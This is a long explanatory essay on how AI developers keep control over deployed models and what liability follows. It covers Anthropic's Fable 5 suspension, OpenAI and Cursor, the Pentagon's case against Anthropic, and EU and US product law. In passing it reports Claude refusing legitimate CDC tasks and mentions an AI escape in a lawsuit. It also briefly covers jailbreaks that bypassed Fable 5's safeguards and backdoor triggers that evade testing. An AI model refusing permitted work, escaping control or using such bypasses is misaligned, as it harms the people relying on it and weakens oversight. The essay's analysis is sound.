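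The developer can change a model's instructions much faster, because this doesn't require changing the weights. Models usually receive instructions that users don't see, placed ahead of each request. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the instructions for Anthropic's Claude that describes events after Claude's training ended and gives directions for discussing them. A developer could use the same method to make the travel agency's AI agent favour non-refundable rooms. The agency can read the instructions it wrote, but it may never see the developer's and can't delete them.

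After releasing a model, a developer can still add filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic added one to Claude Fable 5 weeks after releasing it in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocks a known method of getting round the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Users can't switch the filter off, but they know when it has blocked a request. If Anthropic hadn't told them, they might have noticed only that some answers were worse.

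A developer can also replace the whole model while keeping its name and price. Developers often let customers stay on a numbered version until the developer retires it. Without that option, the agency has to accept the change and, if nobody announces it, can detect it only by testing. Suppose the agency makes 20 test bookings every morning. If version 8 gets one order in fifty wrong, there is about a two-in-three chance that all 20 will look normal. The agency would need about 150 test bookings to cut the chance of missing the fault to 5%.

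### Reading the logs

A developer can read a customer's logs without changing the service, so the customer normally can't tell. Some customers refuse in advance by negotiating contracts under which nobody stores their data, and The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* reports that such arrangements helped make the coding tool Cursor popular. But the text still has to pass through the computers that run the model, and the customer usually has to trust the developer to keep its promise.

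Anthropic did not give Fable 5's customers this choice. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required 30 days' retention of customer data so that it could study and counter "jailbreaks" (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and admits that the policy creates real problems with customers. A travel agency that objected would have had to use a different model.

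### Suspending one customer, or everyone

The developer can suspend an account by rejecting the access key that the customer's software sends with each request. The travel agency would find out as soon as a request failed. It could not force the request through, though its contract might entitle it to notice or compensation. A sudden stop can also cause harm. If the AI agent had booked a family's flights but not their hotel, somebody at the agency would have to find the incomplete booking and finish it.

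Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. It also withdrew Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 that afternoon, the US government had sent Anthropic an export control directive to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

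CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic says it suspended all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The government therefore forced the suspension, but Anthropic's lack of information about its users made it a general one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower suspension next time, but would require collecting more information about everyone.

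The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic later said the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could do the same, and it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a finding it considered narrow. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it complied with the order while it argued. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

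On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which according to Bove included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Throughout, customers could not keep using the model, however harmless their work was.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

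A developer that withholds future versions leaves the current one running, so the effect is slower. A deployer will notice if the developer announces the decision or if competitors get a newer model. The deployer has few grounds to object unless its contract promises new versions.

OpenAI combined this power with a threat of suspension in its dispute with Cursor, which offers programmers a choice of models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and would supply no future models in the meantime. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract provided for. The contract also gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

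OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. Musk had also sued OpenAI and lost earlier in the year, so concern about the terms may not have been OpenAI's only motive.

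Cursor could do little except negotiate. Its co-founder Michael Truell said the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, he said, so losing them would hurt Cursor much less than it would hurt a travel agency that relied on a single model.

Cursor's users had more options. They could have paid OpenAI directly and entered their own access keys, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* warned that these keys would not work with features such as autocomplete and background agents. OpenAI was willing to keep serving the programmers but objected to supplying them through a company that Musk controlled.

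When 12 November came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it set no new deadline. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model, and that the deal strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. The companies have published few details of these protections, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither disclosed the financial terms.

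The shutoff therefore never happened. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, but the ability to cut off a customer probably helped it negotiate. A deployer that depends on a developer's service may have to accept new terms even if the developer never suspends the service.

### Four ways to supply a model

The travel agency could instead use a copy of a model in its own cloud account or one run by a cloud company. It could also download the weights or buy a device with a model inside, such as a check-in kiosk for its office. The table shows what the developer can usually still do in each case, though contracts and technical details vary, particularly in the cloud.

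| Power | Developer's own service | Customer's or third party's cloud | Downloaded weights | Device the maker can update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape behaviour through training | Yes, effects last | Yes, effects last | Yes, effects last unless further training changes them | Yes, effects last |
| Change instructions or filters | Yes | Only with access or the host's help | No | Yes, by update |
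| Replace the version | Yes | Only with access or the host's help | No | Yes, by update |
| Read logs | Yes | Only if the host shares them | No, unless the user's software sends them | Only if the device sends them |
| Suspend one customer | Yes | Usually through the host | No | Often, if the device connects to the maker |
| Withdraw the model from everyone | Yes | Usually through each host | No, but it can stop offering new downloads | Only from devices that connect |
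| Withhold future versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A cloud arrangement can leave the developer with nearly all its powers or very few. If the developer manages the service on rented computers, the customer may hardly notice a difference from using the developer's own service. If the customer runs the model in a closed environment and installs each update itself, the developer may have to ask the customer to make any change. The next section covers the disagreement between the Pentagon and Anthropic about how much control the developer keeps in such a setting. During the Fable 5 suspension, customers also lost access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. When Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July, it could only promise to re-enable access through those three as quickly as possible.

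The maker of a device typically sends updates over the internet, and the device installs only software that carries the maker's digital signature. The travel agency might therefore own the kiosk but be unable to install another model on it. The agency could refuse an update by disconnecting the kiosk, but it would then miss security fixes and might be unable to take bookings. It may not notice an update if the kiosk installs it overnight and displays no version number.

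### Why downloaded weights can't be called back

A program runs a downloaded model by loading the file of weights and using its numbers to calculate each output, which requires no contact with the developer. The developer has no account to suspend and no connection through which to send a stop command. It can remove the file from its website, but existing copies will still work. It could supply the model with a program that checks for permission every day, but someone with a usable copy of the weights can run them with different software.

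A licence might still entitle the developer to demand that the travel agency stop using the system, but the developer would need a court's help to enforce that right. If the agency had passed copies to strangers, even a court order might not reach every copy.

Training sets the numbers stored in the model's file, so its effects go wherever the file goes. A model that learned to favour one hotel chain will keep doing so on the agency's own computers, even without an internet connection. The agency could train the model further to correct this, but only if it discovered the preference, and the new training might not remove the preference completely.

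Filters are easier to remove. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Fable is safer for general use partly because of separate programs that run on Anthropic's side. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without those programs, leaving mainly the refusals that Anthropic had trained into it. This is a serious argument against releasing the weights of dangerous models. Downloading also prevents the developer from fixing errors directly. If the developer discovered the 40-room error after the agency had downloaded version 8, it could publish a corrected version, but the agency would keep using the faulty one until somebody there replaced it.

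### Who has which kind of control?

When the travel agency uses the model through the developer's own service, control is split as it was for the 40-room booking. The agency has the right to direct the AI agent's work, the developer has most of the ability to change or stop the model, and each knows things that the other doesn't.

When the system runs in a third party's cloud, the agency keeps the right to direct the work, but the host can stop the computers. The developer may also be able to stop them if it manages the service. The developer still knows the most about the model, but it may know nothing about a particular booking unless the host or the agency shares the records. If the agency runs the cloud environment itself, it has both the right to direct the work and much of the host's ability to stop the computers.

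If the agency downloads the weights, it has the right to direct the model within the terms of the licence and the ability to change or stop it. But it doesn't gain the developer's knowledge of the training, so it could have complete practical control over a model that favours one hotel chain and never discover the preference. The developer may know about the preference but be unable to correct it in the agency's copy.

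The kiosk's owner has the right to decide how to use it and can unplug it. Usually only the maker can change the model inside, and the sale contract should specify when it may do so. If the kiosk sends its logs to the maker, the maker may be the first to learn of a fault. Otherwise, the maker can still replace the model but may have to wait for the owner to report a problem.

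## Can a developer control a model that it says it cannot reach?

Anthropic supplies the US military with a model that runs in a closed environment, where a developer keeps few of its usual powers. Cloud companies host the model, and the Pentagon decides how to use it. In March 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. It claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war, which Anthropic swore it could not do.

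Two courts have ruled on the dispute and reached opposite results. Neither found that Anthropic could access a model the Pentagon was already using. The harder disagreement is over whether the company still controls the model through the training it did beforehand.

### The contract dispute

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under looser terms than those for ordinary customers. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

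In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

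Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Within days Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first statute before Lin in San Francisco and the designation under the second in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

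The two prohibitions were only promises in a contract, not a "veto" that would have let Anthropic block an operation. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might have had a claim for breach once it found out. According to Lin's order, it had no technical means of enforcing the terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

### What Anthropic said it could not do

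According to Anthropic's sworn evidence, once it has provided a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access the model, change it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot affect what the model does.

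A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. They give it requests like those it would receive in real use and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

On this account, Anthropic controls only how it trains the model and whether it supplies future versions. It can offer a replacement, but the Pentagon can turn that down and keep using the old version.

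Lin accepted this evidence because the government offered nothing to contradict it. That is normal in litigation, but it is a weaker reason for trust than a technical demonstration. (A later section covers how a developer might prove that it has no access.)

### The government changes its argument

The government first based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

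The memo contained no explanation of how Anthropic could do any of this, and Lin found none elsewhere in the government's record. Drift is a risk for a machine that keeps learning, like Matthias's lift, but the Pentagon's copy of Claude stays the same until someone replaces it.

Michael also made a more concrete complaint, that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander who needed an answer within minutes would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. But it concerns the Pentagon's right to use the model in a particular way, and the model would work the same whether or not Anthropic answered the call.

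By the time Lin ruled, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had access after deployment. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Instead, it argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. The interference it feared would therefore happen during training, months before any operation.

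The judges in Washington had already discussed the same worry at a hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still be concerned that the model was unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

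The worry that Claude is unpredictable is separate from the worry that Anthropic controls it, and the two conflict to some extent. If training produces behaviour that even Anthropic can't foresee, Anthropic has less power to make Claude serve the company's views. The Pentagon could still reasonably hesitate to use an unpredictable model in combat, but it would have the same reason to hesitate over other developers' models.

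### Two rulings on training, updates and refusals

On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She held that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the government had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage Claude. The record contained nothing about the Pentagon's ability to test each model before using it, or about why such tests would fail to reveal drift and hidden biases.

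On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. But the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

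*Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's observation that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude". Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. This is consistent with Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't enforce its contract terms by technical means, because a developer can train a model to refuse some kinds of request and still have no way to make a particular customer obey a contract.

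On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic can only offer the Pentagon a new model, which then has to pass other people's tests. "Push updates" could therefore give the wrong impression, because it can suggest an update that installs itself overnight, as a phone's can. This process makes a harmful update much easier to stop, but if the Pentagon distrusted the new model, it would have to choose between using it and keeping an ageing one.

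The majority also relied on occasions when Claude had supposedly refused tasks that the government requested, even though Anthropic had since resolved the problem. In its California briefs, the government emphasized one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Lin gave it little weight. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix this. Nothing suggested that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly.

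Refusals by the commercial version are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave, but they show that a trained model can refuse legitimate work without anyone intending it to. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

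### What "manipulate" means

Section 4713 covers the danger that someone "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", read with the words around it, requires malice, which Hegseth had never found. The majority disagreed. According to Anthropic's later petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, whether the statute applies depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

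There are arguments for both readings. "Otherwise" usually introduces more things of the same kind, and someone who sabotages a system or plants a malicious function in it is an enemy. But Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests it didn't want the word to apply to all of them.

The difference in wording also explains how the two rulings can coexist. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and subverting something usually implies bad intent. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that statute and "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

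Henderson read section 4713 more narrowly. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk that permits a blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her test depends on whether the supplier is open about what it is doing. Under the majority's test, both declared and concealed restrictions could count as manipulation.

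The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and thought Hegseth was responding to the failed negotiations.

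The D.C. Circuit majority asked whether Hegseth had reasonable grounds for his fear, and it gave him considerable latitude. Its decision should therefore not be read as a finding that Anthropic controls Claude once the Pentagon has it. The panel showed the same caution in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the panel as reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

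### Does training a model count as controlling it?

A trained refusal is arguably a form of control because it goes wherever the weights go, even into the most isolated computer system. For a commander in the middle of an operation, a refusal may be as bad as a remote shutdown. In one respect it is worse, because nobody at Anthropic could lift it remotely.

Testing reduces this danger but can't remove it, because a rare fault can escape many tests, as it could with the travel agency's test bookings. A saboteur could also train the model to fail only when a request mentions, say, a particular city, so that it passes every test that leaves the city out. AI researchers also call such a hidden trigger a "backdoor", although it doesn't give anyone access to the system. The Pentagon can't rule this out by inspecting the model's billions of numbers, so it has to trust the developer to some degree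 with every new version.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who set the terms of war should be accountable to the public.

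Anthropic's position is that a maker who openly limits a product isn't operating it. A speed limiter stops a van's buyer from driving at 150 km/h, but the manufacturer doesn't choose where the van goes, and a buyer who needs to go faster can choose a different van. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and says Congress designed section 4713 to thwart intentional sabotage by hostile actors. The Pentagon knew about the restrictions from the start. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, and Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other vendors to choose from.

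Training also differs from control because a developer can't use it to respond to events after the model is delivered. Suppose Anthropic's staff learned that the Pentagon was using Claude in an operation they thought was wrong. They could complain or refuse to supply the next version, but they couldn't stop the copy already in use. They also couldn't have trained it to object to an operation that nobody had planned yet, except in very general terms.

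The van comparison is limited because a speed limiter does one thing, which the manufacturer can state in the brochure, whereas no developer can list every request that a language model will refuse. The CDC discovered some of Claude's refusals only by using it. Customers also find it harder to decline a feature once the product is in place. Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace Claude, which suggests that the Pentagon could not switch suppliers immediately.

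A bigger problem with the government's argument is that it applies to every developer, because all of them train their models and most hope to sell new versions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries that if the ability to manipulate a product is enough, the government could also designate a logistics firm that won't send employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. In California, the government answered that it couldn't trust Anthropic. But trust depends largely on what one thinks a company's motives are, and the D.C. Circuit held that motives don't matter under the statute.

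The majority could reply that Anthropic set itself apart by insisting on restrictions that other suppliers had not asked for. That is a good reason to buy from the others, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a model, since a company planning to do that would have found it easier to sign the contract without objecting.

Training gives a developer lasting influence over what a model will and won't do, and a buyer is entitled to care about that. But "control" seems too strong when the buyer knows about the restriction, can test the model, decides when to use it and can replace it. The word would fit a hidden trigger, because the buyer has no chance to respond to it. Similarly, if a developer openly rules out non-refundable rooms, the travel agency is free to choose another model. If the developer secretly trains in a preference for a hotel chain, it makes some of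 the agency's choices for it.

### The request for a rehearing

For now, both rulings stand. Lin's decision blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors not do any business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its own systems and prohibit contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if told to.

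On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argued the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.

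The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept when two federal courts have reached opposite results on the same company and model, even if they were applying different statutes.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think the dissent and the conflict with Lin's decision improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. If it does and adopts Henderson's reading, an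 open restriction would no longer be enough to support the designation. The government would need evidence that Anthropic might secretly alter the model, and Lin found none in the record before her.

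## Does keeping access make the developer responsible?

The judges in the Anthropic cases disagreed about whether a developer controls a model it can't reach. The travel agency's developer runs the model on its own computers and can replace or suspend it at any time, so it can't claim the model is out of its reach. That access seems a good reason to hold the developer responsible for what the model does.

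The idea that responsibility follows control is much older than AI. A landlord who rents out the flats in a building but keeps control of the staircase usually has to keep it safe. American courts similarly hold a company liable if it hires a contractor, keeps control over part of the work and uses that control carelessly.

But the principle needs limits. Nobody would blame the agency's electricity supplier for failing to prevent the 40-room booking by cutting off the power, because it didn't know about the fault and had no right to interfere. A developer is in a very different position if it can replace a faulty model, has test results showing the fault, and has a contract that lets it step in. The difficult cases are those in which the developer could prevent the harm but doesn't know about the fault.

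### The power to update

The EU has written a version of the principle into law. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products that they first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it through the cloud, and an AI system's developer counts as its manufacturer. According to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government reasoned that manufacturers who send updates or connect their products to online services can still prevent defects after releasing them.

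Article 4 defines "manufacturer's control" broadly. A manufacturer has control over a change if it makes the change or consents to someone else making it. It also has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". A developer can therefore have control of a model it has never updated. The definition doesn't mention reading logs or suspending accounts, so a kiosk maker that could switch its kiosks off but not update them might fall outside it.

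Control matters mainly because it can remove a defence in Article 11. A manufacturer normally avoids liability if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. For example, a company that sells a safe kettle isn't liable for a fault that a repairer introduces later. The manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, such as an update, a connected service or a substantial modification. If version 7 of the booking model was safe and version 8 is dangerous, the developer can't defend itself by pointing out that the agency signed up for version 7.

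The developer can also lose the defence by doing nothing, because Article 11 covers a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". Suppose that a year after release, criminals invent a kind of email that makes the model use stolen passwords. The model hasn't changed, but the developer could have sent a fix. The pre-publication text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) qualifies this rule in recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law. The recital excuses a manufacturer if the product's owner fails to install an update, and it states that the Directive creates no duty to supply updates. A developer can therefore stop supporting a model, but it may have to compensate people the unsupported model injures.

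Keeping control also extends the period for which the developer must keep up with research. A manufacturer has a separate defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. If the manufacturer still controls the product, this includes knowledge that emerged after the sale. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, whether or not the developer was aware of it.

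### Which losses the Directive covers

The Directive protects claimants like the hotel guest who broke her wrist. She would have to prove that the model was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the developer refused to hand over relevant evidence, the court would presume the defect unless the developer disproved it. The court could also presume a defect if the technology made proof excessively difficult and she showed that a defect was likely. The developer couldn't limit its liability to her by contract, or reduce it by blaming the agency.

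Only human beings can claim, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim. The European Union limits the covered harm to death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The agency can't recover its $12,000, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. The traveller who paid $150 extra for another hotel has no claim either, and the hotel can't claim for its corrupted lock software.

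Under the Directive, a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand becomes strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Contract and national law still govern those losses, so the Directive will do little about the most common mistakes of agents that shop and book. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

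A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed debate partly to harm that AI agents cause during testing. The existing Directive probably doesn't cover that harm, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. It would therefore probably not cover an escape like the one in *California v. OpenAI*, even though the developer had more control than anyone else.

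### Late and uneven national laws

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own law, and most were slow to prepare. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. It did not list Germany as finished, although Germany had published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

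If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person there may have to rely on older law, because a claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret that older law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The national laws also differ. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which helps claimants. In Germany, judges can order third parties as well as defendants to disclose evidence, so a guest who sued only the agency might still obtain the developer's logs. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in the UK, proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products, but doesn't expect to publish its final report until late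 2027.

Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that a later substantial modification or update may bring a product launched before the deadline under the new rules. A developer that launched its model before then may therefore not stay under the old rules for long.

### Providers and deployers

The Directive determines who pays after an injury, whereas the EU's AI Act assigns duties beforehand. Its most detailed duties, which don't apply yet, concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must manage the system's risks, monitor it after sale, and correct, withdraw or disable it if it breaks the rules. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and stop using it and alert the provider if it appears dangerous. Each must keep the automatic logs it controls. Hotel booking isn't a high-risk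 use, so these duties wouldn't have prevented the 40-room order.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, if the travel agency starts using its booking model to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of the resulting system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must supply information and reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

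In this case, responsibility depends more on who chose the purpose than on who controls the model. The developer might still host the model and be able to change it overnight, but it would no longer be the provider of the hiring system. That is fair to a developer that didn't know about the new use, though it leaves a small agency with duties it may be unable to carry out alone. The developer still has some duties under the Act. According to the Solicitors Journal, since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their own obligations.

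A developer that breaks safety rules is also more likely to lose a later lawsuit. Under the product liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

### Duties after sale in the United States

American law is less demanding of a manufacturer once it has sold a product. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement of products liability, which many courts follow, a seller must warn customers about a danger discovered after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. The seller must have known, or had reason to know, about a substantial risk. It must also be able to identify and reach people who are probably unaware of the risk, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the cost of warning them. Some states recognise a narrower duty.

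A duty to recall or repair is rarer. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and then handles it carelessly. In 1995 Michigan's Supreme Court refused to impose a duty to recall or repair an industrial press sold years earlier. Judges worry about the cost of tracing old machines, and that sellers would be discouraged from improving safety if every improvement required them to repair everything already sold.

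These worries are much weaker for a model that the developer hosts. The developer has a list of its customers, can warn them all within an hour, and can restore version 7 without anyone returning anything. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014) that as sellers gain more information about their products and more access to them, their duties after sale could expand. American courts have not settled whether the power to fix a product remotely creates a duty to do so.

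The developer may not be able to rely on the recall rules, because it hasn't really parted with the model: its own computers run version 8 each time the agency makes a request. It is closer to a restaurant that can stop serving soup it knows is bad than to a factory that may struggle to get back tins of soup it sold last year. Continuing to run version 8 after learning of a serious fault looks more like ordinary carelessness than a failure to recall something.

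A developer can also take on a duty by promising to act. If it tells customers that it monitors for abnormal orders, and the agency removes its own checks as a result, the developer may be liable for monitoring badly.

### When should the developer suspend the model?

Negligence law requires reasonable care, which American lawyers often explain with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L* (*B* < *P* × *L*).

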